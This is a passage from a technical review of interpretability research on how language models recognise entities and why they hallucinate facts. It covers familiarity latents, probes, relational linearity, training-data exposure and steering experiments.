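| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the answer position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the answer position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
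| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral, the best detector scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. The detector in the first row of the table is the closest to a familiarity signal, since it uses the position where researchers found the known-entity latents. It works well when the model's answer has little to do with the person and poorly when the model has recalled something about the person that doesn't answer the question.

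Llama's internal vectors fit this explanation. By layer 25, the vectors at the answer position had spread apart for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. For unassociated errors, the average was still about 0.5. We would expect this if information specific to each person had reached the answer position in the first two groups, but much less of it had for unassociated errors.

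Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how the errors were selected. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depend on attention to the subject, so it's unsurprising that attention to the subject doesn't distinguish them from correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and point to separate tests, with similar results, in which they corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens and at the answer position. These tests are only partly independent, because information about the subject still has to travel through attention to affect the answer. The poor detection scores are more persuasive, because the probes could use any linear difference between the groups.

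The two kinds of error don't correspond exactly to the two rows of the first table, either. Even in the most popular of three groups of people, unassociated errors (34% of prompts) outnumbered associated ones (14%). A model can recognise someone and still make up a spouse for them without using any information it has stored about that person.

The overlap also makes it hard to train a model to abstain. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts that it had completed correctly. It then declined 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously completed correctly, so the training did not help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When the researchers trained it on associated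 errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

### Famous athletes and invented titles

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found a similar gap using a measure that needs no labels. Brzezinka asked four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify athletes, writers, musicians and cities in one sentence each. A third of the names were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

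The measure captures how widely activity spreads over the neurons of an MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and 1/IPR is the effective number of active neurons. Four neurons with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have an IPR of 0.25, so the effective number is four. With activations (3, 1, 1, 1), the IPR is 0.58 and the effective number is about 1.7. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the $p_i$, which is higher when activity is more spread out.

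The better of these two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every type of entity and every model. It did far worse at separating right from wrong answers about the 42 famous athletes. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them, and tried three cut-offs for how many of the five had to be right. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side of the cut-off, the better measure had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78.

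Even those scores are inflated, because each is the best result from dozens of layers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of famous and invented athletes, choosing the best layer still gave an AUROC of 0.70 or more about one time in twenty. With half as many athletes, chance results would probably be higher. A trained linear probe reached 0.93 in the 11B model, which hints at some information about correctness. But the same kind of probe scored only 0.58 in the most evenly balanced comparison, which used the 1.5B model.

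Larger models were much more accurate but not much better at recognizing famous athletes. The 1.5B model gave five acceptable answers for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the 11B model, yet both separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. The smaller models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

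Brzezinka reports better results on correctness from semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, with scores of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test included all 126 athletes, and the models had little or nothing to recall about the obscure and invented ones. As with the two strangers in the example of four people, including them could raise the score of any measure that tracks familiarity, so these scores can't be fairly compared with those from a test on famous athletes alone.

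### A signal just before the answer

A better predictor would need to consider the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in chat models, using questions about the same four types of entity. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. They read the SAE latents at the last token before the answer, which comes after both the entity and the relation.

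This time they compared how strongly each latent fired, not how often, because a latent could be active for both right and wrong answers but at different levels. They scored each latent with a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation, and *n* is the number of answers. As before, they favoured latents that did well on every entity type.

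A large t-statistic doesn't guarantee that a latent detects wrong answers well. Suppose a latent's activations average 2 for 400 right answers and 4 for 400 wrong ones, and are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 5. The t-statistic is about −5.7, far beyond what chance would produce. But the two groups overlap so much that the AUROC is only about 0.61.

The best latent in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732. Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" latent and think it represents uncertainty. In ordinary web text, it fires on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game whose release platforms have not been announced. They found latents with a similar pattern in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

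This latent may plausibly carry a signal about the question, but the test doesn't rule out that it only tracks familiarity. The score combines errors about known and unknown entities, so a latent that only tracked familiarity could also score above 0.5. The test also excludes basketball players, because Gemma 2B declined almost every question about them. As with the Haiku circuit, a cleaner test would compare questions about the same entity.

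In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence that models have such a signal. They trained linear probes on vectors recorded after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. In three open model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia questions predicted which questions the model would get right, including in other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. A model's "I don't know" replies also correlated strongly with the probe's score. But the probes generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning. Trivia questions also tend to differ in both entity and relation, so these probes might be relying partly on familiarity too.

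### Invented names that still get answers

In the bottom-right cell of the first table, the model neither recognises the entity nor has learned the fact, so it should decline to answer, but many models answer anyway. Brzezinka found that the Bielik models declined only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of whom don't exist.

Models have very little information about fictional names. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the words that a model's internal vectors promote for real and fictional names in the same sentence. Tesla's name brings up alternating current and Curie's brings up radioactivity, but fictional names bring up only fragments of the names themselves. The content of the false answer must therefore come mostly from something other than the name, and Lu and colleagues propose that it comes from the relation.

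To test this, they built a benchmark called SyntHal from 15 of the factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues compiled. The relations include a company's CEO and headquarters, a person's father and occupation, a landmark's country, and a star's constellation. For each relation, they made up 200 subjects, such as Dalete Systems, Tedoso Hall and the star Bolo-03459. They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for all 3,000 and found possible matches for only five, all superheroes.

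None of these questions has a right answer, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. Lu and colleagues asked the questions to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each reply as a refusal or a hallucination. Gemini's labels matched human labels on all 200 replies the researchers checked.

They measured relational linearity separately, using real subjects and objects. For each relation, they took a vector **s** for the subject from a middle layer and a vector **o** for the object from a late layer, and fitted a linear map plus a constant to three quarters of the pairs:

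$$(W_r, \mathbf{b}_r) = \underset{W,\mathbf{b}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i \in T} \lVert \mathbf{o}_i - (W\mathbf{s}_i + \mathbf{b}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

*T* is the set of training pairs. The last term, with λ = 1, penalises large weights, a method called ridge regression. Without it, infinitely many maps would fit the training pairs perfectly, since every relation had fewer pairs than the vectors have dimensions. They then tested the map on the remaining quarter of the pairs, *E*:

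$$\Delta\cos = \underset{j \in E}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\cos(W_r\mathbf{s}_j + \mathbf{b}_r,\ \mathbf{o}_j) - \cos(\mathbf{s}_j, \mathbf{o}_j)\right]$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose a subject's vector is (1, 0) and its object's is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If the map returns (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the object is 0.8, and Δcos for that pair is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. A high average Δcos across pairs means one map works well for the whole relation.

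Models gave more false answers for relations with a higher Δcos. The table gives the correlation across the 15 relations for each model, and the average share of false answers under three instructions:

| Model | Correlation | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | "If you do not know the answer, respond exactly: I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
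| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations are for the first instruction. For example, Δcos is 0.62 for company CEO and 0.92 for star constellation. According to the hypothesis, a model can easily produce a constellation for a star it has never encountered, but it has no comparable shortcut to the name of a company's CEO. This is only a tendency. One model placed Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, as the hypothesis would suggest, but another reply named a "Golan Vekstein" as the CEO of Dalete Systems.

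A little algebra shows how a linear map could supply an answer about a stranger. Split the vector for an invented star into a part **t** that all stars share and a remainder **e** that is specific to its name. The map then gives

$$W(\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{e}) + \mathbf{b} = (W\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{b}) + W\mathbf{e}$$

The first term is the same for every star and might point towards constellations in general. For an invented star, the second term contains no real information, but the first can still push the model towards naming a constellation.

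Lu and colleagues did not test this mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and never applied them to the invented ones, so it's unclear whether the maps would predict the models' false answers. They describe their findings as "correlational at the relation level" and suggest that patching or steering could test for a causal link.

The instructions mattered more than the differences between relations might suggest. Qwen answered 87% of the questions at first, but none once it had an explicit way to decline. This suggests the models could already have declined many of these questions. But SyntHal contains only invented subjects, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen had become better at judging which questions to decline or would also have declined questions about real people.

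### Plausible errors and the number of possible answers

Linearity also predicts what kind of mistake a model makes about real subjects. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 wrong answers to questions from the original dataset and had a language model with web search judge whether each was plausible, meaning at least the right kind of thing, such as "France" for a question about a country. About 81% were plausible, and the share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

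One model attributed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, to Nike, which counted as plausible because Nike is a real company that makes products. Another answer named Salomon Menuhin as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, which counted as implausible because the judge was told to reject people who don't seem to exist. That rule makes it harder for wrong answers about parents and CEOs to count as plausible, since it is much easier to make up a personal name than a continent.

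When models answered questions about real subjects, they were also more often right if the relation was more linear. Linearity might therefore help a model both recall facts about familiar entities and make up facts about unfamiliar ones.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that some relations have few possible answers. There are seven continents, so a model can easily guess one and a map can easily learn to point towards them, whereas a company's CEO could be almost anyone. Lu and colleagues tested this by measuring how varied the true answers are for each relation. One of their measures was the effective number of answers, exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the answers. Four equally common answers have an effective number of 4, but if one answer accounts for 97% of cases and the other three for 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.2.

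Δcos remained a significant predictor of false answers in five of the six versions of this control. The exception controlled for the logarithm of the effective number of answers. Together with average differences between the models, this measure explained 61% of the variation in false-answer rates (adjusted R²). Adding Δcos raised this to 65%, but the effect of Δcos was not significant (p = 0.09).

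Even the five positive results may look stronger than they are. The 60 data points in the analysis are the same 15 relations repeated in four models. The researchers allowed for this repetition when they controlled for how real the invented names looked, but not when they controlled for the variety of answers. The type of relation clearly matters, but it is much less certain whether linearity matters separately from the number of plausible answers.

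Other checks were more favourable. The correlation held when the researchers controlled for the length of names and prompts and for how real or fictional the invented names seemed to a language model. It also stayed positive whichever relation they removed, although a single relation can have a large influence. Removing superheroes' archenemies raised Gemma's correlation from 0.66 to 0.80. The correlation was also positive in two larger Mistral models, at 0.90 with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 with 123 billion.

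### Using relation and familiarity together

SyntHal finds large differences between relations even though all of its subjects are invented, which keeps familiarity roughly constant. A familiarity signal that responded only to the name wouldn't capture these differences. However, SyntHal didn't measure the models' familiarity signals, so some types of invented name may have seemed more familiar than others. The Bielik study keeps the relation constant by asking the same question about every athlete, and finds that the model's internal activity still separates famous names from invented ones. A relation label couldn't separate them because it would be the same for every athlete.

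A relation scheme therefore helps predict false answers even though it leaves out whether the model recognises the entity. Someone deciding which of a model's answers to check could use both the relation and the model's familiarity with the entity. If the question is which country Tedoso Hall is in, familiarity could show that the model has no information about the building, and the relation could show that it is likely to name a country anyway. Lu and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before a model answers questions about highly linear relations.

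This combination would still miss many associated errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because the name is familiar and the relation is ordinary. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources because the internal signals they tested are too similar to distinguish these errors from correct answers.

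## What the familiarity signal measures

A model has stored more facts about a famous footballer than about an invented one. The famous player's name also appeared more often in its training data and may look more natural to it. An internal signal that separates the two players could be tracking any of these differences.

The familiarity signal could measure stored facts, exposure to a name, or how natural the name looks, and these differ in how well they predict whether the model can answer a question. Stored facts would be a fairly good guide. Exposure would be less reliable, because a model can see a name often without learning much about the entity. The look of a name would fail as a guide for an invented player with an ordinary name. The evidence so far suggests that the signal mainly reflects exposure and stored knowledge, which usually rise together, and that spelling contributes less.

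Most of this evidence comes from trained probes, so it may not apply equally to the SAE latents in Gemma. It also doesn't show that models use the signal. Che and Li found that the Gemma latents barely change the model's behaviour when they stay within their natural range.

### Predicting how much a model knows

A few months before Ferrando and colleagues described their latents, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict a model's knowledge of an entity from the entity's name alone. They took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities that vary widely in popularity. They wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each entity from Wikidata triples and recorded the share that the model answered correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly.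 Ferrando and colleagues counted correct answers in a similar way, but sorted entities into two groups instead of keeping a graded score.

To predict this share, Gottesman and Geva gave the model the text "This document describes George Washington" and recorded the vectors at the last token of the name. They used three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled every number to lie between 0 and 1, averaged the three vectors into one vector **z**, and trained a probe with one weight per number:

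$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\cdot\mathbf{z}}}$$

The probe's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the share it predicts. The probe was tested on entities it had not seen in training.

Across six models with roughly 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. No probe could have reached a correlation of 1, because five questions give a noisy measure of knowledge. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, luck alone will typically move its score about 22 percentage points away from 40%.

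The probe's advantage over page views depends partly on how the views are scaled. A few celebrities get a huge share of all views, which weakens an ordinary correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tested page views on a logarithmic scale. This raised the correlation between page views and the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B from less than 0.4 to 0.65, almost level with the probe's 0.66. The probe still did better for the other models and tasks.

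Some of the probe's success may also come from recognising types of entity. Gottesman and Geva trained a version whose inputs are the words that the entity's vector promotes. For Pythia 12B, words like "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy, while fragments like "jo" and "dep" lowered it. A probe could therefore do fairly well by learning that the model tends to be accurate about politicians and football clubs, without measuring how accurate it is about a particular one.

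A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the probe measures more than the type of entity. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. The model's accuracy on questions about the entity rose by 0.16 on average, and the score from the original probe rose by 0.18. Each entity's type stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase. But the training increased both exposure and knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two raised the score.

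The same training made the model worse at questions about other entities, although their probe scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities whose accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 but whose probe scores had not dropped. When they copied each entity's vectors from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. The facts were still in the vectors, but the later layers had stopped the model from producing them. At least for these selected entities, the probe tracked the facts the model had stored more closely than its ability to answer questions about them.

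The score rates the entity as a whole. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might predict 55% accuracy on questions about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name his military academy. The same gap between recognising an entity and recalling a fact about it leads to false answers about familiar people.

### Does the signal rise with exposure?

If the signal reflects exposure, it should increase gradually with how often an entity appears in a model's training data. Brzezinka tested this in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* with 1,440 real and invented Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each of the four types has 300 real entities, divided equally among ten bands of Polish Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented ones with names of similar token length.

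Brzezinka asked twelve chat models who or what each entity was, and recorded their internal vectors at the last token of the question. For each model, a probe learned to distinguish entities in the three most popular bands from invented ones. Brzezinka then ranked all the real entities by probe score and by page views, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table also shows the result for the measure from the earlier Bielik study, which uses how widely activity spreads over a layer's neurons:

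| Family | Model size | Probe | Spread of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik | 4.5B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik | 7B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik | 11B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| PLLuM | 4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM | 8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM | 12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 4 | E4B | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 0.076 | 0.039 |
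| Qwen3 | 4B | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The Bielik and PLLuM models, which were trained heavily on Polish text, have probe correlations from 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Size can't explain the difference, because the smallest Bielik model scores far higher than the largest Qwen3 model. The other measure separates the two groups less clearly, with no correlation in PLLuM 4B and 0.19 in Gemma 4 12B.

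PLLuM's developers built two of its models by continuing to train existing ones on Polish text, so each can also be compared with its original. The correlation rose from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.277 in the PLLuM model based on it, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in the PLLuM model based on that. Architecture and size stayed the same in both pairs. The PLLuM models also had their own instruction tuning, which might explain part of the change, but the extra Polish text is the more likely cause.

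This is fairly good evidence that a model's training data affects the signal. The twelve models aren't twelve independent samples, though, because models in the same family share much of their training. The probe's training also favours popular entities by design, which could raise the correlations for every model but can't explain why the Polish ones score higher.

The results don't separate exposure from stored knowledge. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time for entities in the least popular band and 68% for those in the most popular. Training on more Polish text gives a model both more encounters with Polish names and more facts about the people named.

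### Popularity as a stand-in

In Brzezinka's study, page views and Wikidata sitelinks worked equally well as measures of popularity. Sitelinks connect a Wikidata item to pages about it, roughly one per Wikipedia edition that covers the entity, so Wikidata already contains a proxy for familiarity. But sitelinks are part of an item's metadata, not its properties, so the relation schemes that researchers build from Wikidata properties leave them out.

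Adding the count to a scheme wouldn't be enough, because a single number for each entity can't explain why the probe's scores follow popularity in Bielik 11B but hardly do in Qwen3 14B.

Popularity is also an imperfect measure of exposure. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured exposure directly, which was possible because the developers of the OLMo models published their training data. They searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for the names and aliases of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. From a larger sample of each type, they kept the 200 entities that appeared most often and the 200 that appeared least often, 2,000 in total.

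Page views had an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with exposure. The correlation was only 0.10 among the rarest entities and 0.41 among the most common ones. Much of the high overall figure comes from the choice of two extreme groups. If every common entity ranked above every rare one on both measures, but the order within each group were random, the overall correlation would still be 0.75. Page views are therefore good for distinguishing well-known entities from obscure ones, but poor for ranking the obscure ones.

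The same arithmetic applies to Brzezinka's pilot study, which used equal numbers of famous and obscure entities and found an average correlation of 0.75 between familiarity and page views. Brzezinka reports that a relationship remained among the famous entities alone, but the ten-band dataset is a much better test of whether familiarity is graded. In its lower bands, though, noise in the page views could hide a real relationship with exposure.

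Mozafari and colleagues also had two OLMo models judge which of two entities was more popular. The rankings from these judgments correlated with exposure at 0.74 and 0.80 overall, and at about 0.3 among the rarest entities, where the correlation for page views was only 0.10. The models evidently retained some information about how often they were exposed to even rare names. This finding concerns the models' answers and doesn't identify the internal signal behind them.

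Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, connect exposure to internal vectors more directly. They had Gemma 4 31B invent names that sounded similar to real ones, such as Australian-sounding replacements for the cyclist Allan Peiper. They then searched the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, for samples of the real and invented names. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times.

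Linear probes at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. The best layers were just before the middle of the model, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their latents. The probes performed worst on people's names in questions about places of birth and death, and the invented names in that category also appeared most often in the Pile. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these accidental appearances made the two groups harder to separate, which is what we would expect if the signal tracks exposure. But this is only one category of names, and people's names may also be harder to distinguish by appearance.

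### How much comes from spelling?

Invented names can be unusual for reasons unrelated to the entities they name. To estimate how much this matters, Brzezinka trained classifiers on only the letters of each name. The best classifier used short character sequences and separated real Polish entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. The probes reached 0.859 to 0.934 in the largest model of each family.

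The probes therefore have information that the spelling classifier lacks. But the classifier's score of 0.786 is well above chance, so the invented names do look different from real ones. Spelling could also contribute more than this score suggests, because a language model was trained on far more Polish names than the classifier was and may be better at detecting odd ones.

The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models add to this concern. Their probes separated real from invented entities fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.859, but the scores barely changed between obscure and popular real entities. If the probes mainly tracked exposure, a village that almost nobody looks up should score closer to an invented village than Warsaw does. Spelling may account for more of the separation in these models. Or Polish page views may be a poor guide to which Polish entities these multilingual models encountered.

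The best evidence that the signal doesn't just detect badly invented names comes from a comparison of famous and obscure real athletes. In the earlier study of Bielik models, Brzezinka found that the spread of activity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00.

That study also compared obscure real athletes with invented ones. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82, when it should have been close to 0.5 if the models knew neither group and spelling didn't matter. Brzezinka treats this result as an upper bound on the contribution of spelling and plausibility, since the models may have been slightly familiar with some of the obscure athletes. A trained probe reached 0.82 to 0.91 on the same comparison, so spelling and plausibility could contribute more to a probe's score.

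Where researchers read the signal also matters. Brzezinka read it at the end of the question because a strange spelling probably affects the vector more at the name than at the end. Ferrando and colleagues, Gottesman and Geva, and Srinivas and colleagues read it at the last token of the name, so strange spellings may have affected their results more.

Brzezinka tested another surface effect, the language of the question, by replacing the Polish words for "Who is" with the English ones and leaving the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC in the other. On entities the probes hadn't seen, those for Bielik kept 98 to 100% of the matching same-language score, but those for Gemma 4 kept only 74 to 93%. A probe that keeps 74% of an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.70, losing more than half of its advantage over chance, which is 0.5.

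The signal in Bielik therefore doesn't depend much on the language of the question. The spelling of the names never changed, so the test can't rule out an effect of spelling. English questions also didn't improve the signal in Gemma 4, so the problem there seems to be the Polish entities, not Polish grammar.

It may be impossible to separate naturalness from exposure completely. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures how probable a model finds the *L* tokens of an entity's name:

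$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

Suppose a model gives a first name a probability of 0.01 and the surname that follows a probability of 0.5. The score is (−4.6 − 0.7) / 2 ≈ −2.7. If the surname instead has a probability of 0.001, the score is about −5.8. Across 22 models, the score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views.

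Repeated exposure to a name in training text raises the probability a model assigns to it. Researchers can control for whether a name follows ordinary spelling patterns, but if they also control for the probability the model assigns to the exact name, they may remove much of the familiarity they want to measure.

### One entity under several names

Exposure could mean exposure to an entity or to a particular name for it. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same entity. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the main article, and compared 15,888 of these alternative names with the article titles.

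Pythia 12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified his pseudonym, Jack Back, as an actor. Conversely, it gave the wrong sport, baseball, for José García Castro, but correctly gave soccer for the same man under the name Pepillo II.

In a pilot using PopQA, Pythia 12B answered correctly under one name but not the other in 23.7% of pairs. When it was right under the article title, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time. In the main experiment, models were most robust to small changes in spelling, punctuation or accents, and least robust to aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, such as misspellings, generally fell between the two.

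Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each entity appeared in the training data under any name, and how often it appeared under the name in the question. They calculated partial correlations, which show how strongly accuracy is related to one count after removing what the other explains. These are the results for Pythia 12B:

| Name in the question | Mentions of the entity | Mentions of that name |
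|---|---|---|
| Article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

The correlations are small, but they suggest that training on an entity under one name helps a model answer questions that use another. For alternative names, how often that specific name appeared in training also matters a little. The model's factual knowledge is therefore only partly tied to a particular name.

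Nishida and colleagues studied answers and did not examine internal vectors. When Pythia gets Jack Back's occupation wrong, its familiarity signal might be low, or the model might recognise the name but fail to recall the occupation. Researchers could find out which by measuring the signal for both names. For now, the closest evidence is the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B that fired on "Michael Joordan".

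### Claiming to recognise invented people

Models sometimes report recognising people who were made up for the test. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models the names of 995 public figures, along with control names, and asked whether they recognised a specific real person. The prompt told the models not to guess. The table shows how often they claimed to recognise each kind of name:

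| Name | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Same first name, new surname | 4.0% | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| Same surname, new first name | 3.3% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated invented name | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |

Sharing a first name or surname with a celebrity didn't make a false claim more likely, so partial matches with famous people can't explain these errors. The unrelated names matched the public figures' region and gender, and some may have sounded like they belonged to well-known people.

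Some of the claims may also have been correct. Wang and Song checked the control names against Wikidata and excluded any that belonged to people with ten or more sitelinks. An "invented" name could still belong to a real but less prominent person, so the figures are probably upper estimates of false recognition.

The results also don't show that an internal signal misfired, because a model can lean towards "Yes" even when its latents mark a name as unfamiliar, as Gemma 2 2B did. The commercial models might have the same bias, or their signals might respond to plausible names. Outside researchers can't easily tell which is true without access to the models' internal vectors.

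A stricter test produces almost no false recognition. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models to describe 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They counted an entity as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the question. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less. Such low scores are nearly guaranteed, because there are no true facts about fictional people to give, but they show how much recognition rates depend on whether researchers accept a model's claim to recognise an entity.

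### Names seen often but little known

The most useful test cases would be entities that a model has seen many times but knows little about. Li and Shi's data suggests some candidates. The average model recognised 9% of the people listed as authors on the GPT-5 system card and 10% of those listed in the DeepSeek-V3 report, compared with 40% of ordinary working researchers. If copies of these lists appeared often in a model's training data, a signal for exposure should be high for these names, while a signal for stored knowledge should be low. Li and Shi didn't count how often the names appeared, so researchers would first have to check this in a model with public training data.

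In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 language models that would suit such a test. They first labelled the entities mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained the models, which have up to 1 billion parameters, on that text. The labels include indirect mentions, so "the team" can count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. They found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly.

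Researchers could use these models to compare a familiarity signal with three separate numbers for each entity: how often its name appeared in the training text, how often the text mentioned it in any form, and how many questions about it the model can answer. The models answer only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, but 66% when the subject and answer often appear together in the training data. Researchers would therefore have many entities to study that a model has seen but knows little about, though the results might not carry over to much larger models.

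## Does the model use these features?

A model can respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use. Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question by adding the unknown-entity latent's direction at about twice the length of the residual stream, and the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 20 times the baseline activation. Changes that large might affect the reply through parts of the network that react to the direction only at extreme values. Researchers have to vary the signal within its natural range and measure abstention to find out whether familiarity controls it in ordinary use.

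Che and Li tested this for the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues picked out in Gemma 2 2B, and found little effect. They found larger effects for broader familiarity directions, but these effects were opposite in Gemma and Llama.

### How far steering goes beyond the natural range

A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on inputs that nobody has edited. Che and Li measured this range for the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions about unknown entities, at the last token of each name. They read the latent before its JumpReLU threshold, so some readings were negative. The median was 4.8, half of the readings lay between 1.5 and 8.5, and the highest was 31.7. Steering at α = 400 takes a typical reading to 117.8. (The increase is 113 and not 400 because the encoder registers only about 28% of a push along the latent's own direction.)

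The original steering result held up when Che and Li repeated it, with 197 of 400 questions switching from an answer to an abstention and only 13 switching the other way. This increase doesn't depend on the original search for stock phrases, but the claim of almost 100% abstention does, because that search counts 53 more steered abstentions than Che and Li's classifier.

Their follow-up on 400 new questions, which edited the latent only at the last token of the name, also tried a value near the top of the natural range:

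| Setting | Typical reading | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 | 148 |
| Near the top of the natural range | 15.5 | 154 |
| Level reached by the published steering | 116.9 | 196 |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

The latent may have a weak effect at every strength, which becomes noticeable only at levels the model never reaches by itself. Raising the reading by about 112 units added 12 percentage points. A strictly proportional effect would add about 1.1 points for a 10.7-unit increase, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li observed. These numbers therefore don't show that strong steering works through a different pathway from weak steering. Either way, the latent's natural variation at this token can explain few of Gemma's abstentions.

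### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests swap values between two questions of the same type, one about an unknown entity and one about a known entity. The difference in abstention between the unknown-entity and known-entity questions is the natural contrast, and the tests measure how much of it a feature accounts for.

- Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. If the feature is enough to cause abstention, the model should start declining.
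- Removal copies the value the other way. If abstention depends on the feature, the model should start answering.
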